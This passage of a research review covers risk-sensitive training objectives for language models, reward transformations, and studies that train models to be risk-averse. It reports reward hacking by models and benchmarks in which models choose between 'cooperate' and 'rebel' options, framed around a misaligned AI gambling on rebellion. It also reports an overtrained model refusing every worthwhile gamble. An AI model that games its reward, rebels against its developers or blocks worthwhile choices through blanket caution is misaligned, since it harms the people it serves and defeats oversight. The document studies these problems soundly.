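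Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use an exponential utility instead. In this report's notation, they maximise the entropic risk with a negative β. This objective moves from the average reward towards the highest reward as β becomes more negative. They want to make the model explore, because pretraining leaves it with a strong preference for a few kinds of answer, and ordinary training tends to reinforce the best of these instead of finding better ones.

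For example, suppose a model gives the best answer 1% of the time, a second answer 80% of the time and a third 19% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.49, so the best and second answers both score above average. But the second answer gets far more updates, and its probability rises so quickly that the best answer becomes rarer. With β = −8, the second answer scores just below the baseline that replaces the average, and the best answer becomes more likely.

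Jiang and colleagues found the same effect in a bandit with 100 actions, where the agent started close to an action with a reward of 0.6. The agent stayed there under risk-neutral training, but found the action with a reward of 1 when trained with β of −4 or below. Every action had a fixed reward, so the utility function acted only on the randomness of the agent's own choices. They also proved that, beyond some point, making the agent more risk-seeking slows learning.

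They then trained language models from the Qwen and Llama families on maths problems. Across six benchmarks, the risk-seeking version of GRPO improved pass@k over standard GRPO while keeping or improving the accuracy of single answers.

With 0/1 grades, these objectives again differ only in how much weight they give to hard and easy questions. The table shows how much a small increase in p counts at three levels of difficulty. It includes rejection sampling, which trains only on the right answers. Davis and Recht show that this is close to maximising ln p.

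| Objective for each question | p = 1% | p = 50% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward: p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idealised GRPO: 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Rejection sampling: ln p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Best of 8: 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 7.5 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| Exponential utility, β = −2 | 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The last two objectives are risk-seeking about answers, but both are concave in p, so they reward even performance across questions. For example, a model that gets each of two questions right half the time has a total pass@8 score of 1.99, while a model that always solves the first and never the second has a total of 1. Best-of-8 training therefore favours the first model, although both average one right answer when they try each question once. An observer who saw only the results for each question might call this training cautious.

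The extra weight on hard questions can make single answers less accurate. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that ordinary training focuses most on questions of medium difficulty, while training for pass@k shifts the focus to harder ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how this can reduce accuracy. For one question, raising pass@k always raises p, but all questions share the same network, so an update that helps with a hard question can hurt on others. Best-of-8 training gives a question at p = 1% about 120 times the weight of one at 50%, so harm to the easier question has little effect on the training objective.

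Jiang and colleagues argue that their method limits this drawback because it never stops learning from easier questions. Some pass@k methods stop learning from a question once its estimated pass@k is perfect. For pass@8, this happens once 9 of 16 sampled answers are right, because any 8 of the 16 must then include a right one. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) addresses a different problem, the instability of training for the highest of several continuous rewards, by adjusting the weights to average zero.

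*RiskPO* (2025) belongs to another line of work, which starts from risk measures such as CVaR and shapes the whole distribution of rewards instead of its average. Designers have to choose carefully whether to apply CVaR within each question or across questions. Within a single question graded 0 or 1, the average of the worst 10% of answers is zero unless p, the chance of a correct answer, is above 90%, so the model would learn nothing from harder questions. Across questions, the worst 10% are the hardest ones, so a risk-averse objective directs effort to hard questions, much as a risk-seeking objective does when applied within each question.

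### Transforming the scores of a reward model

Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no answer that a program can check. For these tasks, engineers train a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model produces answers that score highly but that people don't consider better, such as long and repetitive ones.

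One defence is to flatten the top of the scale, so that the model gains little by raising an already high score. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that transforming the scores reduced this kind of hacking, especially among high-scoring answers, and spread improvements more evenly. The benefit was larger when training combined scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. With raw scores, the model could pursue extreme harmlessness scores and then exploit the helpfulness scorer to make up for what it lost. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses utility functions from economics for the same purpose and reports better models, but leaves open whether the gains hold for larger models.

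*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the estimated probability that people would prefer an answer to a reference answer. If x is the difference between the two scores, the reward is

σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This value always lies between 0 and 1, which the paper says made its training stable. But the curve is S-shaped, so it makes a model risk-averse about scores above the reference and risk-seeking about scores below it, as clipping does.

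Taking the logarithm of σ(x) avoids this. The logarithm is concave everywhere and nearly linear for very bad answers, so an answer that scores −20 remains about twice as bad as one that scores −10. With σ(x) itself, both are worth practically zero. A concave reward can therefore protect against falsely high scores as a bounded one does, but without hiding how bad the worst answers are.

Either way, this caution is about errors in the scores. Very high scores are often reward model errors, so giving them less weight makes sense even if the designer is risk-neutral about the true quality of answers.

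### Attitudes measured before and after training

If grading can make a model reckless and reward transformations can make it cautious, training should measurably affect how models choose between gambles. Several studies have looked for this effect.

*AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compared a base model with versions fine-tuned to be more ethical. The researchers asked each model 100 times how much it would invest in a fund that tracks the US stock market. The base model invested the most, and the version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless invested much less. The gap remained even when the prompt told the models to love risk.

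*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave lottery questions to ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini and compared their choices with survey answers from four groups of people. Both models were generally more risk-averse than the people, and 4o more so than o1-mini. Their risk attitudes also differed between English and Chinese versions of the questions. The study didn't include versions of the models from before their final training, so it can't show where the risk aversion came from.

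*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared models at different stages of training. Models trained to follow instructions made choices that fitted standard utility functions. The choices of pretrained models and models trained on human feedback did not fit any of the functions tested, so a single number for their risk aversion would mean little. The researchers could also change risk preferences through further training, which worked across different models.

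These results suggest that post-training changes how models answer questions about risk, but they don't show that reward design is the reason. A model fine-tuned on careful, responsible text might recommend cautious investments because such text does. The language effect supports this explanation, since the payoffs were the same in English and Chinese. A model's answer about a hypothetical investment may also be a poor guide to what it would do with real money.

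The experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues isolate the effect of the reward much better, but they measured abstention on puzzles and exam questions. A more direct test of risk attitudes would give lottery and investment questions to their trained copies of the model, which differ in little besides the penalty. If the copy trained with a penalty of 10 also turned down more gambles than the copy trained with none, the grading would have changed the model's attitude to risk beyond puzzles and exams.

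## Experiments that train language models to be risk-averse

The studies of lottery and investment questions measured attitudes that models already had. Two studies from 2026 instead trained models towards a chosen attitude to risk and tested whether it held when the stakes or the format changed. The training is meant to improve safety, because a risk-averse AI with goals its developers did not intend might accept a modest, reliable payment instead of gambling on a rebellion.

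### Constant absolute risk aversion

Both studies use the same utility function for a gain or loss of x dollars:

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Its certainty equivalent is the entropic risk with β = 0.01 per dollar. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the calculation is

E[exp(−0.01X)] = 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.684

Certainty equivalent = −100 × ln 0.684 ≈ $38

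The agent takes a sure $39 over this gamble but turns down a sure $37. It still accepts good bets. For example, it values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, so it prefers that chance to a sure $5.

Increasing an already large prize adds almost nothing to a gamble's value, because u never rises above zero. A gamble that pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth less than −100 ln(1 − p) dollars to the agent, however big the prize. That limit is about $69 for a 50% chance and $11 for a 10% chance. Losses have no such limit, and a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as a sure loss of about $540.

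The word "constant" means that the agent's wealth does not affect its choices. Neither do unrelated gambles, because the certainty equivalent of two independent gambles together is the sum of their separate certainty equivalents. A trainer can therefore work out the right choice from the options alone, without knowing what the agent owns or expects to earn. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay that recommends this kind of training, points out that only CARA and risk-neutral agents have this property.

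### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Trainers can afford to offer only small gambles, but the safety argument concerns very large stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether risk aversion carries over from small gambles to enormous ones. The researchers trained models only on gambles with prizes up to $100 and used prizes up to $1 million for validation, the checks made while developing a method. The final tests used prizes up to $10 million and then sums such as $2.6 × 10⁷⁷, with an explanation in the prompt that such a sum stood for a correspondingly vast quantity of resources.

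In the main tests, the target agent prefers a "cooperate" option, while a risk-neutral agent prefers a "rebel" option with a higher average payoff. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, cooperated at the largest stakes.

| Training method | How it works | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers that apply the target utility function | 70% |
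| Tie training | The same, but some questions have two or three equally good options | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to favour the target agent's answer over a risk-neutral one | 52% |
| Activation steering | A vector added to the running model's internal activity pushes it towards caution, without changing its weights | 39% |

Some of the learned caution therefore persisted across an increase of 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. But even the best versions rebelled about 30% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

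Steering is the least settled of the four methods. According to an earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, it worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. The result may depend on how researchers find the steering vector. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) got much more control from vectors found by matching a model's choices to its internal activity than from vectors found by comparing pairs of prompts.

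Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scored risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Recognising the right reasoning is easier than producing it, so a model trained with those scores might choose correctly less often than that.

### What a high-stakes question measures

One medium-stakes question from the benchmark shows how little these tests reveal about the exact degree of risk aversion. The model has $70,000 and chooses between

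- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The average gains are $14,280 and $678,800, so a risk-neutral agent takes the second option. The target agent takes the first, although it values both options as equivalent to sure losses of about $69,800. It values the first only $45 more than the second, almost entirely because the first has a lower chance of losing everything.

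An agent with a β about 400 times smaller would make the same choice. So would a model that picked the option less likely to end badly, without a measure of how much risk is acceptable. A high score at large stakes is therefore good evidence that the model is cautious, but weak evidence that it learned the target utility function.

A low score also doesn't imply that a model is risk-seeking, since many cautious people would take the second option too. This helps explain how Qwen3-8B can score 2% even though *AI as Decision-Maker* found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes models more risk-averse. Across 50 models, a 10% higher ethics score lowered risk appetite by 2–8%, which is small compared with the distance to this target.

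### Training from a written character

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) replaced example answers with a description called a "constitution". The constitution listed 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and included the CARA formula. The researchers then used distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour.

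The student and the teacher start as the same model, but only the teacher sees the constitution. The student answers an open-ended question, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. The teacher does not write its own answer. Instead, it assigns a probability to each token the student wrote, and the student receives a reward for that token of

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

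A token scores about 0.69 if the teacher gives it twice the probability that the student does, and about −0.69 if the teacher gives it half. Over many answers, the student learns to respond as if the constitution were always in its prompt. The training questions covered 16 areas of life and work, from personal finance to farming, and included none of the benchmark's lists of numbered gambles.

Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Gemma models with 12 versions of the constitution. They also retrained the same models with Zhang and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, tie training and preference optimisation. The table gives the average rate of cooperative choices at medium, high and astronomical stakes.

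| Model | Before training | Best character-trained version | Same constitution in the prompt | Best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |

All four models could follow the constitution when given it, but only the Gemma models fully learned it. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. The Gemma models hardly changed for the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, so a short trial on them would have made the method look ineffective.

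The comparison with the older methods is slightly biased towards character training, because the table compares the best of 12 constitutions with the best of three single runs. The older methods also gave inconsistent results. Tie training, for example, reached 89% on the larger Gemma model but only 16% on the larger Qwen model.

The wording of the constitution mattered a lot. At astronomical stakes, Gemma-4-31B cooperated 96.5% of the time with one version and 38% with another. On all four models, statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control…"). Worked examples generally did not help. A control constitution about a small-town mineral museum raised Gemma-4-31B's average cooperation rate only from 14% to 19%, so the content about risk caused most of the change.

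Caution about money carried over to some resources more than others. The best version of Gemma-4-31B made the target choice in 81% of questions about its own computing time, up from 23%. For lives saved, the rate stayed at 15%, and for a user's money it rose only from 21% to 26%. The small rise for a user's money may be the desired result, because the constitution tells the model to be cautious only with its own resources and to follow a user's preferences with the user's resources. Tie training, which gave no such instruction, raised the rate for a user's money to 81%.

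### Changed formats and an overcautious model

A model trained on menus of gambles might learn the format instead of the risk attitude. Dhoot and colleagues therefore ran four tests that changed the format. They hid the decision inside a larger task, required a tool call, replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked the model to divide a budget. A fifth test offered good gambles that the model should accept even though they were close to the target agent's switching point. Each test had 64 to 70 questions.

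| Model | First four tests, before training | First four tests, character-trained | First four tests, best of the older methods | Good gambles accepted, character-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 90% | 57% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28% | 95% | 50% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47% | 77% | 85% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 75% | 83% | 0% |

The Qwen models had done poorly on the menu test but did best on the new tests. One possible reason is that models were told to think briefly and return only a label in the menu test, while the new tests allowed long calculations. In the budget test, the smaller Qwen model typically wrote almost 4,000 tokens before answering. Qwen models trained with the older methods often failed this test because they answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget into the gamble.

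The trained Gemma-4-31B had the highest score on the main benchmark, but it rejected every good gamble in the fifth test. In the budget test it invested nothing, although the target agent would have invested between 8% and 69%. Its typical answer there was two tokens long, too short to include any calculation. The same model with the constitution in its prompt instead of the training accepted every good gamble, which means that training had kept the caution but lost the ability to recognize when a risk was worth taking. A developer who looked only at the high-stakes scores would have picked the trained version.

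### A side effect on patience

Character training also made all four models more likely to prefer short-term reward on a standard set of 1,000 questions. The middle column of figures below shows the average for the 12 risk-averse constitutions.

| Model | Before training | Risk-averse constitutions | Mineral museum constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
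| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

On the Qwen models, the museum constitution produced about half of the increase, so the training process probably caused part of it. On the Gemma models, the museum constitution had little effect, which suggests that the increase came from the content about risk. A model that has learned to prefer a reliable payment might also treat a later payment as less certain, just as a discount factor can account for the chance of not surviving to collect it. Dhoot and colleagues did not test this explanation. Scores on general knowledge questions hardly changed, and the effects on power-seeking were small.

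### From imagined money to tools

In most of these tests, the model has to imagine that it has a bank account. The tool-call test is closer to real use, and the character-trained models made the target choice in 90–100% of its questions. This is good evidence that the attitude persists when the way the model answers changes. But each question involved a single decision in an invented situation, and the decision had no consequences for the model or anyone else.

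An agent that runs a business or manages a computer system also has to estimate the odds itself. The benchmark states the probabilities, so a model can't ignore a disaster merely because it has never seen one. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) treats estimating the odds as a separate problem and tests 20 models, both with stated odds and with odds they must infer from experience.

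Similar choices can also have different causes. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite average payoff that people will pay only a small amount to play. It found that models can make human-like choices without the mechanisms behind human ones, and so may behave differently when the situation changes. Gemma-4-31B's failure on good gambles is an example, because its blanket refusal to gamble had looked like calibrated caution on the earlier questions.

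A capable model may also detect that the money is imaginary. Forethought therefore proposes offering models choices with real money, such as $4 for certain or a coin flip for $10, then carrying out the choice and letting the model spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. This would test whether the model's risk attitude applies to resources it can use, though still only at small stakes.

### Setting the attitude through rewards

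Zhang and colleagues mainly used examples to train models to be risk-averse, and Dhoot and colleagues used a description. None of these experiments changed a discount factor or clipped a reward. Distillation uses a reinforcement learning update, but it rewards the model for agreeing with the teacher, not for the result of any gamble.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, put risk aversion into the reinforcement learning objective. An earlier method, Risk-Averse RLHF, samples several answers to each prompt and trains on the lowest-scoring ones, which improves their CVaR, but it requires a separate model for each level of caution. Liu and colleagues instead train one model on many levels, so a user can set the tail to the worst 10% or the worst 50% of answers when running it. A small extra network predicts the score at the edge of the chosen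 tail. In tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed nearly as well as models trained for one level each. Building the setting into the model's weights worked more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

This caution applies only to variation in the model's own answers, because with a given prompt and a fixed scorer, the only randomness is in which answer the model writes. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, always giving the highest-scoring answer would be best at every level of risk aversion. The method suits a designer who worries about rare toxic replies, but it does not teach a model to avoid recommending a gamble with a user's savings unless the scorer already penalises that advice.

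Related work has the same limitation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies risk measures to the chance that people prefer one answer to another and cites a version of GRPO that adds entropic risk.

Forethought outlines a method that would link rewards to the CARA target directly. A developer would leave the training reward alone and pay the model an amount w that depends on it, so that the utility of the payment rises in a straight line with the reward. For rewards R between 0 and 1, one such rule is

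w = −100 ln(1 − 0.9R)

A reward of 0.5 then pays about $60 and a reward of 1 pays about $230. A learner that maximises expected reward is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0, so it is also indifferent between a sure $60 and an even chance of $230 or nothing, just as the target agent is. The essay does not report an experiment with this method, and the formula cannot guarantee that a model would come to care about the payments rather than the reward.

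## Which risk attitudes suit agents in high-stakes settings

Training can make an agent more cautious, but a designer still has to decide how cautious it should be, and about what. Philosophers and engineers disagree about this, and an example from Thoma (2022), *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, helps to show where. An automated rescue centre has one team and two accidents to deal with. At the first accident, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody.

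### Put everything into the utility function

The standard approach in AI design is to put everything that matters, including how bad each harm is, into a utility function and have the agent maximise its expected value. A designer who thinks one death is worse than a thousand injuries can build that into the function. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of argument for this approach. One derives it from axioms of rational choice, such as those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The other is that an agent that maximises expected utility does better in the long run.

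As Thoma explains, this approach allows caution only where extra units of a good are worth less and less. If every life counts equally, the rescue centre must therefore be risk-neutral about lives. It sends the team to the second accident, where it saves 1.5 people on average, and would do so even if the chance of success were only 34%. Thoma expects many people would save the one person for certain, even after careful thought, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Of the three actions, the maximiser picks the long shot and ranks the hazard last.

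In practice, the approach needs accurate estimates for rare events. The agent will prefer the hazard to the safe option if it estimates the chance of the loss at below 0.5% when the true chance is 1%. If it uses Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary loss and one imaginary success to the record, its estimate falls below 0.5% after 199 tries without a loss. A run that long has about a 14% chance of happening.

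Having many options makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent can choose safe or any of ten actions like the hazard, each with a true average of zero. If its estimates of those ten have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, at least one will look better than safe about 82% of the time. A maximiser tends to pick the actions whose dangers it has underestimated most.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017) warn in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk* that "cost function hacking", or adjusting costs until a robot seems careful enough, can make it behave irrationally. The worry is realistic, since most of the published driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues checked gave a crash a higher score than staying parked. These are mistakes in the reward values rather than in the standard rule, but high-stakes settings rarely have enough recorded disasters to check those values against.

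### Give bad outcomes more weight

Another answer is to leave the values alone and give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. CVaR does this by ignoring everything outside the worst cases. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility does it more gradually. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

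Value = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p²:

Hazard: −99 + 0.99² × 100 = −0.99

Long shot: 0 + 0.1² × 20 = 0.2

Second accident: 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75

This agent chooses safe, which is worth 0.5, and the first accident, which is worth 1.

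Buchak's theory can explain some common choices that expected utility can't. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the best-known case, from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x. Under expected utility, the first preference requires x to be below 1.1 and the second requires x to be above 1.1. With r(p) = p², Buchak's theory allows both preferences for any x between 1.21 and 2.99.

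To work out which risk measures a robot can sensibly use, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a government agency that makes the robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The size of the deposit measures the robot's risk, and Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for setting it.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another, whatever happens, needs at least as large a deposit |
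| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of $100 adds $100 to the deposit |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum |
| Law invariance | Only the costs and their probabilities matter, not which events cause them |

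CVaR meets all six axioms, as do the average cost and the worst possible cost. The mean plus the variance meets only the last. For example, suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises it picks the second, even though the first is never worse.

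Value at risk, the cost that a robot exceeds with no more than a chosen probability, is not subadditive, meaning that the value at risk of two costs added together can exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. It also does not depend on how large the costs beyond that point are, so it can rank a controller with a 20% chance of costing 10 billion above one that never costs more than 3. A limit on the probability of a crash has the same weakness if some crashes are much worse than others.

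Every measure that meets all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, where the CVaR of the worst 100% is the ordinary mean. A designer can therefore set the degree of caution simply by choosing the weights. With half the weight on the mean and half on the worst 10%, the hazard is worth −4.5, the safe option 0.5 and the long shot 1, so the agent avoids the hazard but still takes the long shot. In the rescue example, the second accident is worth 0.75, so the agent chooses the first.

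Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that the axioms may not suit every task. Subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense when a robot can spread its risks, but less so when a humanoid has to keep its torso upright and its eyes on a target at the same time. For sequences of decisions, they recommend reapplying the risk measure at every step, although they concede the resulting number is harder to interpret.

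### What caution costs

The main objection to giving bad outcomes extra weight is that the agent gives up too much. Majumdar and Pavone note that a car whose only goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". An agent that uses the CVaR of the worst 10% similarly values the long shot at zero, even if the prize is a billion. With the original prize of 20, it gives up 1.5 on average each time it chooses the safe option. A cautious rescue centre saves half a life fewer on average each time it chooses the first accident.

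Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Thoma mentions a nursing robot that must decide whether a symptom justifies calling a human nurse. If the robot is designed to be averse to missing an emergency, it will call too often and take nurses away from other patients, but if it is averse to wasting nurses' time, it will call too rarely. The designer therefore has to decide which losses the robot should avoid. Even then, training an agent to be cautious may not make it so, since the gas-trading agents trained on their worst 10% of returns earned much less with no sign of better protection.

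Caution can improve performance. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are averse to unpredictable behaviour by their partners. In one example, two robots move an object to a target. Each is penalised for its own effort, but both share the benefit. Two risk-neutral robots each supply only a third of the force needed, because each leaves part of the work to the other. A risk-averse robot prepares for a less helpful partner, so it pushes harder. By the paper's formula, both robots do best when each supplies 40% of the force, and further caution makes them work too hard. Qu and colleagues also found games in which risk aversion only lowered performance.

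### Known odds and guesswork

An agent may avoid a gamble because it dislikes a risk it understands, or because it doesn't know how large the risk is. Both attitudes can assign the gamble the same value. The CVaR of the worst 10% equals the lowest average outcome the agent could face if every outcome might be up to ten times as likely as it believes. For the hazard, this raises the chance of the loss from 1% to 10%, which gives the CVaR of −9.

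Majumdar and Pavone explain that any measure that meets the first four axioms can be interpreted as the average outcome under the worst of a set of possible probabilities. Such a measure protects an agent that has somewhat underestimated a danger, but not one that has never thought of it, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

The two attitudes respond differently to more evidence. Suppose the rescue centre is neutral about lives but judges each option by the worst plausible odds. If a few past cases suggest that the second rescue succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time, it saves an average of 0.9 lives at the worst plausible odds, so the centre responds to the first accident. If thousands of cases narrow the range to between 48% and 52%, that average rises to 1.44 and the centre responds to the second. A centre that dislikes known risk, such as the one with r(p) =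 p², responds to the first accident however good the data are.

The long shot works the same way. If its chance of winning could be anywhere between 2% and 20%, its worst plausible average is 0.4, and the agent chooses the safe option. Once the agent knows the chance is between 9% and 11%, the worst plausible average is 1.8, and it chooses the long shot.

Caution when the odds are unknown is easier to defend than risk aversion when they are known, because the agent gives up less reward to it as it learns. Such caution also gives the agent a reason to run a test or ask a person before it acts. Risk aversion when the odds are known needs a different justification, such as the wishes of the people the agent works for.

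### Whose attitude should it be?

Clatterbuck and colleagues offer two models of how an agent relates to its user. In the proxy model, the agent represents the user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. In the tool model, the agent is a product for getting good results, and its developer sets the risk attitude or limits the choice of attitudes.

The choice of model depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if caution is only a strategy for having enough money, but has lost something they value if they also care about not running such risks. The proxy model suits the second view, as well as an assistant that writes emails or arranges meetings in the user's name.

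The best argument for making agents proxies for their users' risk attitudes is that people differ and most are not risk-neutral. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people chose repeatedly between a lottery with two similar prizes and one with a much larger gap between its prizes, as the chance of the higher prize in each rose from 10% to 100%. The point at which they switched to the second lottery showed how risk-averse they were. Depending on the condition, 56–81% were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% were risk-seeking. A risk-neutral agent would therefore misrepresent most users.

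But it is hard to know which attitude to copy. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that measurements vary with the method and the context, and that a person's attitude to the risk of each investment can conflict with their attitude to risk in retirement. They cite illustrative portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 with 30% in stocks and about $892,000 with 80% in stocks. The largest loss in that period was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. A proxy that chose the safer investment every time could leave its user with less than half as much money as one that chose the riskier investment.

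Under the tool model, developers deal with this as a broker does, by offering a short menu with clear information about each option. Schwab's menu has no all-stock or all-bond portfolio, so experts limit the options and the client chooses among them. The objection to this model is that it is paternalistic, because a developer may override a risk attitude that the user holds for good reasons.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an intermediate model, "deference with guardrails", in which the agent copies the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable. A self-driving car should not imitate someone who drives 30 miles per hour over the limit. The agent also needs guardrails when its user is cautious but other people bear the losses. Suppose the user keeps the hazard's gain of 1 but a stranger suffers the loss of 99. The hazard's worst 10% of outcomes now average 0.9 for the user, compared with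 0.5 for the safe option and 0 for the long shot, so a faithful proxy for a very cautious user would choose the hazard.

A developer's duties to outsiders depend partly on how much control it keeps. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two crashes from 2016. A Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck while its driver was supposed to be supervising, so it can make sense to hold the driver accountable. A Google car hit a bus while Google's engineers were responsible for monitoring the car's performance, and the company accepted some of the responsibility. A developer that sets an agent's risk attitude therefore takes on more of the blame for what the agent does.

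The rescue centre is a hard case for the proxy model because the user is the authority that runs the centre, not the accident victims. Buchak argues that someone choosing for people whose risk attitudes are unknown should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. On that view, the team should go to the first accident.

### Judge the whole fleet

A human dispatcher might face this choice once in a career, but a software designer settles it for every centre that uses the program. Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whether an artificial agent should stand in for the individual whose decision it takes over or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents.

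Suppose the same choice comes up 100 times, with independent results. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). In Thoma's other example, a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Someone who especially dreads killing two people may stay in the lane. Over 100,000 such cases, always staying kills about 300 people and always changing lanes kills about 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is 0.7%.

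Thoma concludes that designers and regulators should want each agent to be risk-neutral, because the agents' combined results are then almost certain to be better. The potential victims have a reason to agree. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four people the team could save has a 25% chance of rescue if the team goes to the first accident and a 37.5% chance if it goes to the second.

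Even a cautious regulator can accept this conclusion if it applies its risk measure to the total outcome. Over 100 rescue decisions, the CVaR (the average of the worst 10% of totals) is about 124 lives saved if rescuers always go to the second accident and 100 if they always go to the first. If 1,000 agents each take the long shot once, the worst 10% of totals average about 1,670, compared with 500 if they all take the safe option. A regulator that applied the same measure to each agent separately would choose the safe option every time.

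Entropic risk doesn't change in this way. With β = 1, each independent long shot is worth about 0.105, so 1,000 of them are worth about 105. A regulator with that attitude would take a sure 500 over an almost certain gain of about 2,000.

The most serious objection to the fleet argument is that outcomes may not be independent, because copies of one program can share a mistake that repetition doesn't average out. Suppose a flaw has probability q of making all 100 rescues at the second accident fail. The average number saved falls to 150 × (1 − q), so a risk-neutral regulator prefers the second accident until q reaches one third. A regulator that uses the CVaR of the worst 10% switches to the first accident once q is about 2%. Under comonotone additivity, diversification likewise gives no benefit when the robots' losses rise and fall together.

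If all 1,000 agents' long shots depend on the same event, the fleet has a 90% chance of earning nothing. If all 1,000 take the hazard together, the fleet has a 1% chance of losing 99,000. Risk neutrality in individual agents therefore makes most sense when their errors are independent and people can correct the program after the first failures.

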